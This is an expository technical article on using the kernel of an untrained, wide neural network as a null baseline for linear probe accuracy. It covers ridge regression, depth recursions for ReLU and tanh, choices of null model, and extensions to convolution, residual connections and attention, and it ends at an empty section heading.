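# The kernel of an untrained network as a null model for linear probe accuracy

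## Linear probes, untrained networks and what a null model is

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regressor fitted to a neural network's activations to predict a property of the input, such as the digit in an image, the part of speech of a word or the latitude of a city. The network's weights stay frozen while the probe is trained. When a probe predicts the property well on new examples, researchers usually conclude that the network represents it in a form that a simple readout can use, and often that training produced this representation.

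That second conclusion requires comparing probe accuracy with a baseline, and chance is the wrong baseline. Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed probes as a general tool in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, and one of their first examples was a small, untrained image network. They tested it on the handwritten digits of MNIST, where random guessing has an error rate of about 90%. The probes' error started at 8% and fell to 2% further into the network. Probes can also beat chance on untrained text encoders. *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift* (2023) reports that Conneau and colleagues probed sentence encoders with random weights and reached a best accuracy of 80.7% on a two-way sentiment task.

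A linear probe can score above chance on an untrained network, which has learned nothing about digits or sentiment, so accuracy above chance cannot show that training created the property. A fair test is whether the trained network's probe accuracy exceeds that of a null model, a system that lacks the learned structure in question. An untrained copy of the same network is the obvious candidate. If its layers are wide, we can predict its probe accuracy without sampling any weights, because what a linear probe can decode then depends on a fixed function of pairs of inputs, the conjugate kernel.

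### Why random neurons help a probe

The probed layer produces a vector $h(x)$ of $N$ activations on input $x$. For a property with several classes, Alain and Bengio's probe computes one weighted sum of the activations per class, and a softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. They fit the weights by minimizing cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, without passing gradients back into the network. This problem is convex, so the fit cannot get stuck in a bad local minimum.

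Random layers can improve the accuracy of a linear probe even though, as Alain and Bengio point out, a later layer can never carry more information about the label than an earlier one (the data processing inequality). This is possible because a probe measures only the information that a weighted sum can extract, and a layer can increase that amount without adding any information.

For example, suppose a network has two inputs, each either +1 or −1, and the property is whether they agree. No straight line separates the agreeing pairs from the disagreeing ones, so a linear classifier on the raw inputs gets at most three of the four cases right. Suppose the inputs also feed into three neurons with randomly drawn weights, say (1, 2), (−2, −1) and (1, −1). Each neuron applies the ReLU nonlinearity, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

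| Input | Do the inputs agree? | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 1 + neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | yes | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| (−1, −1) | yes | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| (1, −1) | no | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | no | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The layer maps the four inputs to four different activation vectors. The sum of the first two neurons' activations exceeds 2.5 exactly when the two input values agree, so a linear probe now classifies all four cases correctly.

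These weights keep the arithmetic simple, but most random weights would also work. If the weights come from a normal distribution, a readout that gets all four cases right exists for fifteen draws in sixteen. The exception is when all three neurons output zero for the same two inputs. Adding a fourth neuron cuts those failures to one draw in 64, so wider random layers are more dependable. The ReLU matters just as much, because without it the three neurons would be weighted sums of the inputs, and the probe would again get only three of the four cases right. Alain and Bengio also saw the ReLU's effect in their untrained digit network, where the first ReLU made the biggest difference.

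### From activations to inner products

Machine learning researchers used random layers well before they studied probes. A kernel is a function $k(x,x')$ that scores the similarity of two inputs and equals the inner product of their feature vectors, which may be infinitely long. Kernel methods fit flexible functions using only these scores, but they need a table with an entry for every pair of examples, which is unmanageable for a million examples. In 2007 Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht proposed random features to avoid this table. Their method draws a moderate number of random nonlinear features, keeps them fixed, and fits an ordinary linear regression to them. The inner products of the random features approximate the kernel.

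A linear probe on an untrained layer is a random-features model. Rahimi and Recht started with a kernel and looked for random features that approximate it. For the null model, we start with the random features, which the architecture gives us, and look for the kernel they approximate. *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift* also connects probes on untrained networks to random features, and suggests, without testing it, that the theory of random features may be enough to explain the accuracy of probes on random encoders.

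Why should the kernel be all that matters? The cleanest answer comes from ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on the squared norm of the weights. Stack the activations on $P$ examples into a matrix $H$ with $P$ rows and $N$ columns, and put the labels in a vector $y$. The probe weights that minimize $\lVert Hw-y\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ are

$$w=(H^\top H+\lambda I)^{-1}H^\top y .$$

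This involves an $N\times N$ matrix of neurons against neurons. A short identity turns it into a matrix of examples against examples:

$$(H^\top H+\lambda I)^{-1}H^\top=H^\top(HH^\top+\lambda I)^{-1}.$$

(Multiply out both sides to check it. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, use it to show that the feature view and the kernel view of regression are the same.) The probe's prediction on a new input $x$ is then

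$$\hat y(x)=h(x)^\top w=\sum_{i=1}^{P} h(x)^\top h(x_i)\,\alpha_i,\qquad \alpha=(HH^\top+\lambda I)^{-1}y .$$

The entries of $HH^\top$ are the inner products $h(x_i)^\top h(x_j)$, so the prediction depends on the activations only through inner products between pairs of fitted examples and between the new input and each fitted example. This is kernel ridge regression. Two layers with different neurons but the same inner products therefore give exactly the same probe accuracy.

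Many published probes use logistic regression instead. With a squared-norm penalty, they depend on the same inner products, because the best weight vector is still a linear combination of the fitted examples' activations. However, this vector has no closed-form formula, so one has to compute it numerically.

### Three kernels and how they differ

The conjugate kernel of a layer is the average over neurons of the product of the layer's activations on two inputs:

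$$\Phi(x,x')=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}h_j(x)\,h_j(x').$$

The conjugate kernel is the inner product from the ridge formula divided by $N$, and the division only changes the scale of the penalty $\lambda$. With random weights, every term in the sum is random, but the average settles down as the layer gets wider, as the average of many dice rolls does. In the limit it is a fixed function of the two inputs that depends on the architecture, the nonlinearity and the variances of the weights. Usage of the name varies a little, and the difference matters when the width is modest. Fan and Wang (2020), in *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel*, use it for the inner products in a network of finite width, while Daniely (2017), in *SGD Learns the Conjugate Kernel Class of the Network*, uses it for the fixed limit.

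The NNGP kernel (for neural network Gaussian process) is the covariance of the outputs of an infinitely wide random network. Suppose the output is a bias plus a weighted sum of the last layer's activations, with bias variance $\sigma_b^2$ and readout weights of variance $\sigma_w^2/N$. Then, as Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, derive,

$$K(x,x')=\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2\,\Phi(x,x').$$

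For a probe, the two kernels are nearly interchangeable. Multiplying by $\sigma_w^2$ is equivalent to changing the strength of the penalty, and adding $\sigma_b^2$ is equivalent to giving the probe an intercept with its own penalty. Lee and colleagues treat the random network as a prior over functions and do exact Bayesian inference on the labels. The mean prediction is the kernel ridge formula above, with $K$ in place of the inner products and the noise variance in place of $\lambda$.

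The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, is the inner product of the network's parameter gradients on two inputs. For an output $f$ and parameters $\theta_p$,

$$\Theta(x,x')=\sum_{p}\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta_p}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial\theta_p}.$$

The gradient of the output with respect to a readout weight is the activation that the weight multiplies. So the readout's share of the NTK is the last layer's conjugate kernel, up to scale, and the rest comes from the biases and the earlier layers. The conjugate kernel governs the result of a probe, because a probe fits only a readout on frozen activations. During training of the whole network, the NTK governs how the outputs change at each moment.

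The NTK therefore shouldn't be used to predict a probe's accuracy on an untrained layer, because it accounts for changes to weights that the probe leaves fixed. It can instead help explain when training a network leaves probe accuracy nearly unchanged. *Approximate Inference Turns Deep Networks into Gaussian Processes* (2019) summarizes the result of Jacot and colleagues, who introduced the NTK and showed that, as width grows, it converges to a fixed kernel and stays nearly constant under gradient descent. Lavie and colleagues explain that in this regime, called lazy training, the parameters barely move and the activations stay essentially the same. A probe would therefore score about the same on a lazily trained network as on its untrained copy, however well the network had learned its own task. They add that networks in practice often operate far from this limit, with activations that change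 in training (feature learning).

### Where the kernels came from

Radford Neal noticed in 1994 that a network with one infinitely wide random hidden layer is a Gaussian process, meaning that its outputs on any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. This follows from the central limit theorem because each output is a sum of many independent terms. Christopher Williams worked out the kernel for two nonlinearities in 1997. In 2009, Youngmin Cho and Lawrence Saul built kernels that mimic several layers of ReLU-like neurons, but did not connect them to Gaussian processes.

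*Toward Deeper Understanding of Neural Networks* (Daniely, Frostig and Singer, 2016) contains the most important result for probes. It covers a broad family of architectures, including fully connected and convolutional networks, and proves two things about random initial weights. First, with enough neurons per layer, the inner products of the activations are close to the fixed kernel. Second, the functions reachable by training only the last layer, with weights of bounded size, are approximately the functions of bounded norm in the kernel's function space. The second result both guarantees and limits what a readout with modest weights can decode from a random layer, and a null model needs both. Lee and colleagues, and in parallel Matthews and colleagues, later extended Neal's Gaussian process result to deep networks.

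### Choosing a null

An untrained network is one of several null models. Each keeps some features of the trained case and removes others, so the choice should depend on the claim a researcher wants to defend.

| Null | What it keeps | What a better score for the trained network rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Majority class | The label frequencies | The probe merely predicts the commonest label |
| Shuffled labels | The trained activations, the label frequencies, the probe and its sample size | The probe merely fits noise |
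| Raw inputs | The inputs, the labels and the kind of probe | The property was just as readable before the first layer |
| Full reinitialization | The architecture, the inputs and the labels | Random computation of the same shape does as well |
| Block reinitialization | The above and the trained input embeddings | The trained embeddings do all the work |
| Partly trained checkpoint | The architecture and the training up to that point | Later training added nothing |

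The majority-class null is the weakest, but probe accuracy is easy to misread without it. If nine in ten examples carry the same label, a probe can score 90% by always predicting that label, without using the activations. *Probing with Noise* (2022) controls for this by fitting the probe to randomly generated vectors, from which it can learn only the class frequencies.

Shuffling the labels tests whether a probe's accuracy could come from overfitting. A probe on a wide layer has many weights to adjust, and Alain and Bengio warn that its measurements are meaningless if it overfits. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) uses this control. Its ten-way probe for the shape that goes with a noun reached 99.2%, against 11.5% over 100 shuffles of the labels. Overfitting does not explain a gap that large. However, shuffling destroys the link between inputs and labels for trained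 and untrained networks alike, so it cannot show whether training made any difference.

Full reinitialization, which draws every weight afresh from the initialization distribution, shows how accurate a probe can be without training. This accuracy can be well above the shuffled-label null. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) reports that probes for two-way contrasts had a median accuracy of 0.50 with shuffled labels but 0.653 on an untrained model's residual stream (the running vector to which each layer of a transformer adds its output). A researcher who used only the shuffled labels would have attributed the difference to training. Partly trained checkpoints have a weakness as nulls, because once accuracy is near its ceiling, later training can't raise it much. In the same paper, the median was already 0.998 at the first trained checkpoint.

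Raw inputs are an easy null model to test, but people too often leave them out. In the MNIST example, a probe on the raw pixels already had an error of only 8%, so most of the improvement from guessing to the final 2% did not come from the untrained network's random layers. A raw-input null is harder to define for language because words have no natural equivalent of pixels. A transformer first looks up each token in a table of embedding vectors, then applies its layers. Even a random table gives every token its own vector, so a probe can learn from it which tokens are usually nouns. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which argues for testing interpretability findings against randomized networks, points out that much of what part-of-speech probes find is available from the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers.

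Trained embeddings hold much more than token identity. Block reinitialization accounts for this by randomizing the layers while keeping the trained embeddings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies it to a small language model, Pythia-160M, with probes that predict a place's coordinates from its name. A linear probe on the embeddings alone explains about 45% of the variance, a share that random layers would lower. If the baseline were a fully reinitialized network, geographic information already present in the embeddings would be wrongly attributed to the later layers. Block reinitialization is therefore the better null for claims about what the layers compute, but it is too strict for claims about what training as a whole achieved, because training also produced the embeddings.

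The same work also recommends random rotations of a layer's activations. A rotation preserves every inner product, so by the ridge formula a linear probe scores exactly the same before and after. Rotations therefore can't serve as a null model for linear probes. They are useful for testing claims about individual neurons, because they mix the neurons' activations.

### What the kernel adds to drawing random networks

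Anyone with the code can reinitialize a network, fit a probe and write down the accuracy. So why bother with a kernel?

One advantage of the kernel is that it averages the inner products between activations over all possible random networks, whereas probe accuracy measured on a single network depends on the draw of its weights. The average also describes each individual network when the layer is very wide, because the draws hardly differ. They vary more in narrower layers, and the kernel alone doesn't measure that variation, so a significance test still requires sampling several random networks.

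The kernel can also be computed layer by layer from a formula. For ReLU and several other nonlinearities the formula has a closed form, and for the rest it requires a two-dimensional integral that is easy to compute numerically. Depth, nonlinearity and weight variance appear explicitly in the formula, so one can work out how the null accuracy should change with each of them without running a new batch of random networks every time. If the inputs are trained embeddings instead of raw data, the formula describes random layers on top of those embeddings, which is block reinitialization.

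Random draws produce a number but don't explain it, and the toy network can help with the explanation. Its inputs are the four corners of a square, and the property is whether the two coordinates agree, so opposite corners share a label. If the similarity between two raw inputs is half their inner product, a corner has similarity 1 with itself, −1 with the opposite corner and 0 with each of its two neighbours. Its total similarity to the corners with its own label, including itself, minus its total similarity to the others is 1 − 1 − 0 − 0 = 0, so the raw inputs give a linear readout no signal about the label.

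The same calculation applies to the conjugate kernel of a wide layer of ReLU neurons with standard normal weights. A corner still has similarity 1 with itself. It has similarity 0 with the opposite corner, because a ReLU neuron without a bias never fires on both an input and its negative. With each neighbour it has similarity $1/\pi$, about 0.32. The sum is 1 + 0 − 0.32 − 0.32 = 0.36, which is positive, so a readout can recover the property. If the property is instead the sign of the first coordinate, the sum is 1. The random layer makes agreement readable, but only about a third as strongly as a property that is linear in the inputs, and a probe with few examples or a heavy penalty will learn the linear property first.

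## Computing the kernel layer by layer, and how depth changes it

Researchers often fit a probe at every layer of a network and plot accuracy against depth, so the null model requires a kernel for every layer. The toy example covered only one random ReLU layer. At large width, each layer's kernel is a fixed function of the previous layer's kernel, so we can compute the kernels in order, starting from the inner products of the inputs.

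### The recursion

Consider a fully connected network with $d$ inputs. Each neuron adds a bias to a weighted sum of the values below it, which gives its preactivation, and then applies a nonlinearity $\varphi$. The biases have variance $\sigma_b^2$, and the weights have variance $\sigma_w^2$ divided by the number of values they act on. A first-layer preactivation is a sum of normally distributed terms, so on two inputs $x$ and $x'$ it follows a joint normal distribution with mean zero and covariance

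$$K^{(0)}(x,x')=\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2\,\frac{x\cdot x'}{d}.$$

If layer $l$ is very wide, its conjugate kernel equals an expectation over the two preactivations $u$ and $v$:

$$\Phi^{(l)}(x,x')=\mathbb E\big[\varphi(u)\,\varphi(v)\big],\qquad (u,v)\sim\mathcal N\!\left(0,\begin{pmatrix}K^{(l-1)}(x,x)&K^{(l-1)}(x,x')\\K^{(l-1)}(x,x')&K^{(l-1)}(x',x')\end{pmatrix}\right).$$

The covariance of the next layer's preactivations is then

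$$K^{(l)}(x,x')=\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2\,\Phi^{(l)}(x,x'),$$

and the two steps repeat until they reach the probed layer.

The second layer's inputs are random because they depend on the first layer's weights. Lee and colleagues point out that if we hold these activations fixed, each second-layer preactivation is again a weighted sum of normal weights, so it is exactly normal at any width. Its covariance depends on the activations only through their average product. In the infinite-width limit, this average is the same for every draw of the weights, so the preactivations are normal even when the activations aren't held fixed. At finite width the average varies between draws, and the resulting errors build up with depth.

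The expectation depends only on $K(x,x)$, $K(x',x')$ and $K(x,x')$, so the kernel for each pair of inputs can be computed without using any other example. If all inputs have the same length, it is enough to track one number per pair, the correlation $r=K(x,x')/K(x,x)$, and each layer applies a function that maps the previous layer's correlation to its own.

### A worked example with ReLU

He initialization, a common choice for ReLU networks, sets $\sigma_w^2=2$ and $\sigma_b^2=0$, which keeps the preactivation variance constant across layers. The correlation map then has a simple formula.

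Scale the preactivations to variance 1, and let $\theta=\arccos r$. Two normal variables with correlation $r$ can be written as $u=R\cos\psi$ and $v=R\cos(\psi-\theta)$, where the angle $\psi$ is uniform on the circle and $R^2$ is independent of it with mean 2. The product of the two ReLU outputs is nonzero only when both variables are positive, which happens for $\psi$ between $\theta-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$. So

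$$\mathbb E[\varphi(u)\varphi(v)]=\frac1{2\pi}\int_{\theta-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}2\cos\psi\cos(\psi-\theta)\,d\psi=\frac{\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{2\pi}.$$

Multiplying by $\sigma_w^2=2$ gives the map

$$c(r)=\frac{\sqrt{1-r^2}+r\,(\pi-\arccos r)}{\pi}.$$

Two orthogonal inputs have correlation 0. After one layer their correlation is $c(0)=1/\pi\approx0.318$. For the second layer, $\sqrt{1-0.318^2}=0.948$ and $\pi-\arccos 0.318=1.895$, so the correlation is $(0.948+0.318\times1.895)/\pi=0.494$. It rises to 0.605 after the third layer and 0.872 after the tenth, so the two inputs' activation vectors get closer to parallel with depth.

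The correlations converge because ReLU outputs are never negative. Any two activation vectors therefore share a positive average, and each new layer of random weights acts on this shared part as well as on the differences. Without biases, a larger weight variance doesn't slow the convergence, because multiplying ReLU's input by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor. Changing $\sigma_w^2$ therefore rescales the whole kernel and leaves every correlation unchanged. Biases speed up the convergence because they add the same constant to every entry of the kernel.

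### How fast inputs become alike

For correlations near 1, it is easier to follow the gap $e=1-r$. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, expand the ReLU map around $r=1$ and get

$$e_{l+1}=e_l-\frac{2\sqrt2}{3\pi}\,e_l^{3/2}+\dots$$

It follows that $1/\sqrt{e}$ grows by about $\sqrt2/(3\pi)\approx0.15$ per layer. After many layers $1/\sqrt{e_L}\approx0.15\,L$, which means

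$$1-r_L\approx\frac{9\pi^2}{2L^2}\approx\frac{44}{L^2}.$$

This formula is accurate only for very deep networks. For inputs that start orthogonal, it gives a gap of 0.44 at layer 10, while the exact recursion gives 0.13. At layer 100 the two values are 0.0044 and 0.0036. Most of the error at small depth comes from ignoring the starting gap $e_0$. Including it gives $(1/\sqrt{e_0}+0.15L)^{-2}$, which is 0.16 at layer 10. For an actual null model, iterating $c(r)$ itself is best and takes one line of code.

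Depth shrinks large differences between inputs much more than small ones. Two inputs with an initial correlation of 0.99 start with a gap of $e_0=0.01$, so $1/\sqrt{e_0}=10$, and ten layers reduce the gap only to about 0.0075. Over the same ten layers, the gap between orthogonal inputs falls from 1 to 0.13.

### What this does to a probe

The four-corner toy network shows the effect on a readout. The signal for a label is again a corner's similarity to its own class minus its similarity to the rest. Neighbouring corners start with correlation 0 and opposite corners with −1, so we can compute the signal at every depth by iterating $c$ from those two values.

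| Layer | Correlation of neighbours | Signal, same label for all corners | Signal, sign of first coordinate | Signal, whether coordinates agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.318 | 1.64 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.494 | 2.31 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.605 | 2.70 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.872 | 3.60 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.996 | 3.99 | 0.0036 | 0.0035 |

With depth, the kernel's signal for both real properties shrinks, and the uninformative part, which treats every corner alike, comes to dominate. For a label of ±1 and a ridge penalty $\lambda$ on the kernel's scale, the fitted value has magnitude signal/(signal + $\lambda$). With $\lambda=0.1$, the magnitude for the sign of the first coordinate falls from 0.91 at layer 1 to 0.59 at layer 10 and 0.03 at layer 100. If a researcher used the same penalty at every layer, regression performance would collapse with depth, and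 much of that collapse would come from the penalty.

This part of the problem is easy to fix by subtracting each neuron's mean over the examples, which removes the shared component, and rescaling what is left, which has the same effect as weakening the penalty. The problem is less severe for classifiers, because shrinking every score towards zero doesn't change its sign. The safest approach is to choose the penalty separately at each layer by validation, for both the trained network and the null.

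Numerical precision is a related problem. Lee and colleagues note that a deep kernel carries information about the data only through its difference from its infinite-depth limit. Once that difference is too small for the computer to represent, test accuracy falls towards chance. Fitting a probe to the activations is safer than fitting it to the kernel matrix, because a kernel entry's difference from 1 is proportional to the squared distance between the activation vectors. At layer 100, the kernel entries for orthogonal inputs differ from 1 by only 0.0036, but the activation vectors still differ by about 8% of their length.

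Depth also hurts prediction on new inputs, and no choice of penalty fixes this. To predict a new input's label, the probe needs the input to be more similar to some fitted examples than to others. Suppose a new input has correlation 0.5 with one example and 0 with another. After ten layers the correlations are about 0.898 and 0.872, a contrast of 0.026. The probe can amplify this contrast and the gap $1-r$ between an example and everything else equally, so the useful measure is the ratio of the contrast to the gap. This ratio is 0.43 after one layer, 0.20 after ten and 0.036 after a hundred. For very large $L$ the gap falls as $1/L^2$ and the contrast as $1/L^3$, so the ratio falls as $1/L$. Each example stays more similar to itself than to other inputs, but becomes about equally similar to all of them, so the probe can fit its examples perfectly while learning almost nothing that helps it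 label new inputs.

### Other nonlinearities and the three phases

In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) work out which nonlinearities don't drive correlations to 1. They want random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, as a test case for a conjecture about the limits of interpretability, but their analysis applies directly to the null model.

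They expand the nonlinearity in Hermite polynomials, a family of polynomials that are orthogonal under the normal distribution. If $a_n$ are the coefficients, there are no biases, and the weight variance keeps each input's variance at 1, the correlation map is

$$C(r)=\frac{\sum_n a_n^2\,n!\,r^n}{\sum_n a_n^2\,n!}.$$

The coefficients of this power series are nonnegative and sum to 1. The constant term, $C(0)$, is the correlation that a layer gives to previously uncorrelated inputs, and it is zero exactly when the activation function has zero mean over a standard normal input. Dunbar and Aaronson prove that for a nonlinear activation function with zero mean, such as tanh, the correlation of any two inputs that are not multiples of each other falls to zero exponentially with depth. If the mean is not zero, as with ReLU and its smooth relative GELU, the limit is positive.

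Subtracting a constant from ReLU makes the correlation between two distinct inputs move toward 0 with depth instead of toward 1. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ has zero mean, and its correlation map is $(\pi c(r)-1)/(\pi-1)$. Over three layers, it takes a correlation of 0.5 to 0.43, 0.36 and 0.29, whereas ordinary ReLU takes it to 0.61, 0.68 and 0.74. Subtracting the constant in the probed layer doesn't affect a probe with an unpenalized intercept, but subtracting it in any earlier layer changes the next layer's input. Layer normalization placed directly after a ReLU has the same effect at large width, because it subtracts each input's mean activation. Two random networks that differ only in this shift or normalization can therefore have quite different null accuracies in their deeper layers.

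Biases provide another way to control how the kernel changes with depth. Ben Poole and colleagues (2016) and Samuel Schoenholz and colleagues (2017) studied the recursion for bounded nonlinearities such as tanh and found two phases separated by a boundary. The slope of the correlation map at $r=1$, usually written $\chi_1$, determines which phase a network is in.

- In the ordered phase, $\chi_1<1$ and all correlations go to 1. Biases dominate, and since every input passes through the same biases, all inputs produce nearly the same activations.
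- In the chaotic phase, $\chi_1>1$. Weights dominate, and even similar inputs drift apart until all pairs reach a common correlation below 1.
- On the critical line, $\chi_1=1$, and the approach to the limit is much slower than exponential.

Away from the critical line, the distance to the limit shrinks by a roughly constant factor per layer. For example, a factor of 0.9 gives a depth scale of $-1/\ln0.9\approx9.5$ layers.

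Lee and colleagues tested whether these phases matter for prediction by running regression with the NNGP kernel over a grid of weight and bias variances. Test accuracy was best near the critical line and fell more sharply on either side as depth grew. Near that line, depth need not hurt accuracy. Their best tanh kernel for 1,000 training images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, had 50 layers and reached 37.0%. With 45,000 images, the best had three layers and reached 55.6%. Both kernels were selected by searching over depth and variances together, so these results don't show how much depth alone contributed.

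### Do very deep kernels ignore the data?

The ReLU example suggests that they eventually do. Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz (2019), in *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, answer more carefully by studying the limiting prediction of kernel regression without a penalty, as depth grows and the number of examples stays fixed. If the kernel between a new input and every fitted example tends to the same constant, the limiting prediction is a constant times the sum of the labels. If the labels are centred at zero, that sum is zero, and so is the prediction for every new input.

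Whether this happens depends on the phase. Their main results concern the neural tangent kernel (NTK) of networks with tanh-like nonlinearities:

| | Ordered | Critical | Chaotic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the prediction that depends on the data | Persists at any depth | Falls as 1/depth | Falls exponentially |
| Condition number of the kernel matrix | Grows exponentially | Settles at about half the number of examples | Tends to 1 |

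The condition number is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to a typical small one, and a large value makes the fit sensitive to rounding errors and penalties. In the chaotic phase the kernel matrix is easy to invert but useless for new inputs, and Xiao and colleagues compare such networks to hash functions. In the ordered phase the kernel also tends to a constant, but the predictions still depend on the data because all deviations from that constant shrink by the same factor, so regression without a penalty can scale them back up. In practice, the penalty and limited numerical precision prevent this.

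The same reasoning applies to the conjugate kernel, except that its condition number grows as $L^2$ instead of leveling off, because the gap $1-r$ shrinks while the shared component stays fixed. The ReLU map has slope exactly 1 at $r=1$, and the ratio of contrast to gap computed above falls as $1/L$, as in the critical column. A probe on a deep random ReLU layer therefore loses data dependence at the critical rate and is also poorly conditioned.

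St-Arnaud and colleagues object that taking depth to infinity with a fixed dataset is an unnatural limit. As a dataset grows, a new input is likely to have a closer neighbour in it, and close neighbours stay distinguishable from other examples to greater depth. They prove, for the NTK of infinitely wide ReLU networks, that predictions stay stable and keep depending on the input if depth grows no faster than $1/\sqrt{1-\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation of the closest examples after the first ReLU layer, and training stops early enough that the contributions of directions with tiny eigenvalues don't blow up.

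Their theorem doesn't cover probes, but both of its conditions have counterparts for probes. The depth condition comes from the same recursion for $1-r$ that governs the conjugate kernel, and a ridge penalty limits the influence of small eigenvalues much as early stopping does. So we can reasonably expect a similar result for probes, though nobody has proved it in this work.

This result permits very little depth for inputs spread evenly over a sphere. In one of the paper's examples, with about a billion points in 128 dimensions, $1/\sqrt{1-\rho}$ is only about 1.4. The distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks so slowly in high dimensions that the permitted depth grows roughly as the 127th root of the number of examples, so doubling it would take $2^{127}$ times as much data. Real data permit more depth because they contain many near-duplicates, but the experiments in the main text measure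 the size of the prediction operator and the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel, not test accuracy directly. The result avoids the collapse by keeping depth modest, and very deep random layers remain poor places to fit a probe.

### What depth leaves unchanged

Even at modest depth, adding random layers to a ReLU network gives a probe only limited help in decoding more intricate properties. Bietti and Bach (2020) prove in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes* that the kernels of deep fully connected ReLU networks have the same rate of eigenvalue decay as the kernel of a two-layer network. A kernel's eigenfunctions are the patterns over inputs that it treats separately, and patterns with smaller eigenvalues take more examples to learn. *A Spectral Analysis of Dot-product Kernels* (2020) describes this decay as polynomial, so the eigenvalues of finer patterns fall as a power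 of their rank.

Bietti and Bach derive the decay rate from the kernel function's smoothness, and the expansion near $r=1$ shows why depth doesn't change that rate. One layer turns a small gap $z$ into $z-\frac{2\sqrt2}{3\pi}z^{3/2}$ plus smaller terms, and the $z^{3/2}$ term produces the kink that limits smoothness. For a small enough gap, $L$ layers give approximately $z-L\,\frac{2\sqrt2}{3\pi}z^{3/2}$. Depth multiplies the coefficient of the $z^{3/2}$ term by $L$ but doesn't change the power $3/2$, which sets the rate.

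Individual eigenvalues can still change with depth when the rate is fixed, as in the toy table. The signal for agreement is 36% of the signal for the first coordinate at layer 1, 77% at layer 10 and nearly 100% at layer 100. Depth makes the random layer less biased towards simple properties, but it also weakens the signal for every property relative to the constant part. Null accuracy on an intricate property can therefore rise over the first few layers before it falls. Random layers are less able to improve accuracy on a property that is linear in the inputs.

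Daniely shows that at moderate depth, between 2 and the logarithm of the input dimension, the conjugate kernel's function space contains polynomials of fixed degree with norms of reasonable size. This covers logical rules with a fixed number of terms, such as "feature A and feature B, or feature C", but not, for example, parities over many inputs, which depend on whether an odd number of the inputs are on.

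### Convolution, residual connections and attention

The recursion extends beyond fully connected networks to the architectures that most probed networks use. Greg Yang (2019) proved that random networks have a Gaussian process limit if matrix multiplications and elementwise nonlinearities are enough to express their architecture. This result covers recurrent and convolutional networks, residual connections, attention and the usual kinds of normalization. The quantities that the recursion has to carry from one layer to the next depend on the architecture.

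In a convolutional network, activations have a position as well as a channel. Roman Novak and colleagues (2018) and, independently, Adrià Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2018) derived the limit in which the number of channels goes to infinity. The kernel now compares position $p$ of one image with position $q$ of another. If a filter covers $k$ positions, the recursion for the preactivations is

$$K^{(l)}_{p,q}(x,x')=\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{k}\sum_{\delta}\Phi^{(l)}_{p+\delta,\,q+\delta}(x,x'),$$

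where $\delta$ runs over the positions in the filter. The nonlinearity works as before, on each pair of positions.

How the probe reads the layer then matters a great deal. A probe on the flattened activations uses only the average of $\Phi_{p,p}$, which compares each position with the same position in the other image. A probe on activations averaged over the image uses every pair $\Phi_{p,q}$, so it can match a pattern that appears at different positions in the two images. For 28 × 28 images, the second probe uses 614,656 entries per pair of images, while the first uses 784. Xiao and colleagues found that deep convolutional networks without pooling behave almost identically to fully connected ones in the kernel limit, while pooling changes the results and often improves them. A null model should therefore match the probe's pooling as well as the network's architecture.

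A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output. If the weights in the added branch are independent of everything before them, the kernels add too:

$$K^{(l)}=K^{(l-1)}+\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2\,\Phi^{(l)}.$$

With He initialization in the residual branch, the correlation after each layer is the average of $r$ and $c(r)$. Over three layers, the correlation between orthogonal inputs rises to 0.159, 0.281 and 0.376, compared with 0.318, 0.494 and 0.605 in a plain network. Near $r=1$, a residual layer increases the correlation by half as much as a plain one, so a residual network needs about twice as many layers to get equally close to 1. Multiplying the branch by a small constant slows this convergence further.

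Attention lets each position in a sequence take a weighted average of vectors from other positions, with weights that depend on the content. Let $A_{ps}(x)$ be the weight that position $p$ gives to position $s$. If the value weights are independent of the query and key weights that determine $A$, the kernel after an attention layer is, up to a variance factor,

$$\sum_{s,t}\mathbb E\big[A_{ps}(x)\,A_{qt}(x')\big]\,K_{s,t}(x,x').$$

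Width alone doesn't produce this expectation, because all the channels in an attention head share the same random pattern $A$, and averaging over them leaves the pattern random. Jiri Hron and colleagues (2020) obtained the limit by letting the number of heads go to infinity. A real model has a limited number of heads per layer, so attention is one of the places where the infinite-width kernel is least trustworthy.

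Attention can also cause rank collapse, in which the vectors at different positions become almost identical and the matrix with one row per position approaches rank one. Without residual connections, this happens soon when the query and key weights are small, because every position attends about equally to all the others and receives nearly the same average. A probe for a particular word's part of speech would then fail, since the word's vector would hold hardly anything specific to it, but a probe for a property of the whole sentence could still work. Residual connections counteract the collapse by adding each position's own vector back in.

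### Trained embeddings as the first kernel

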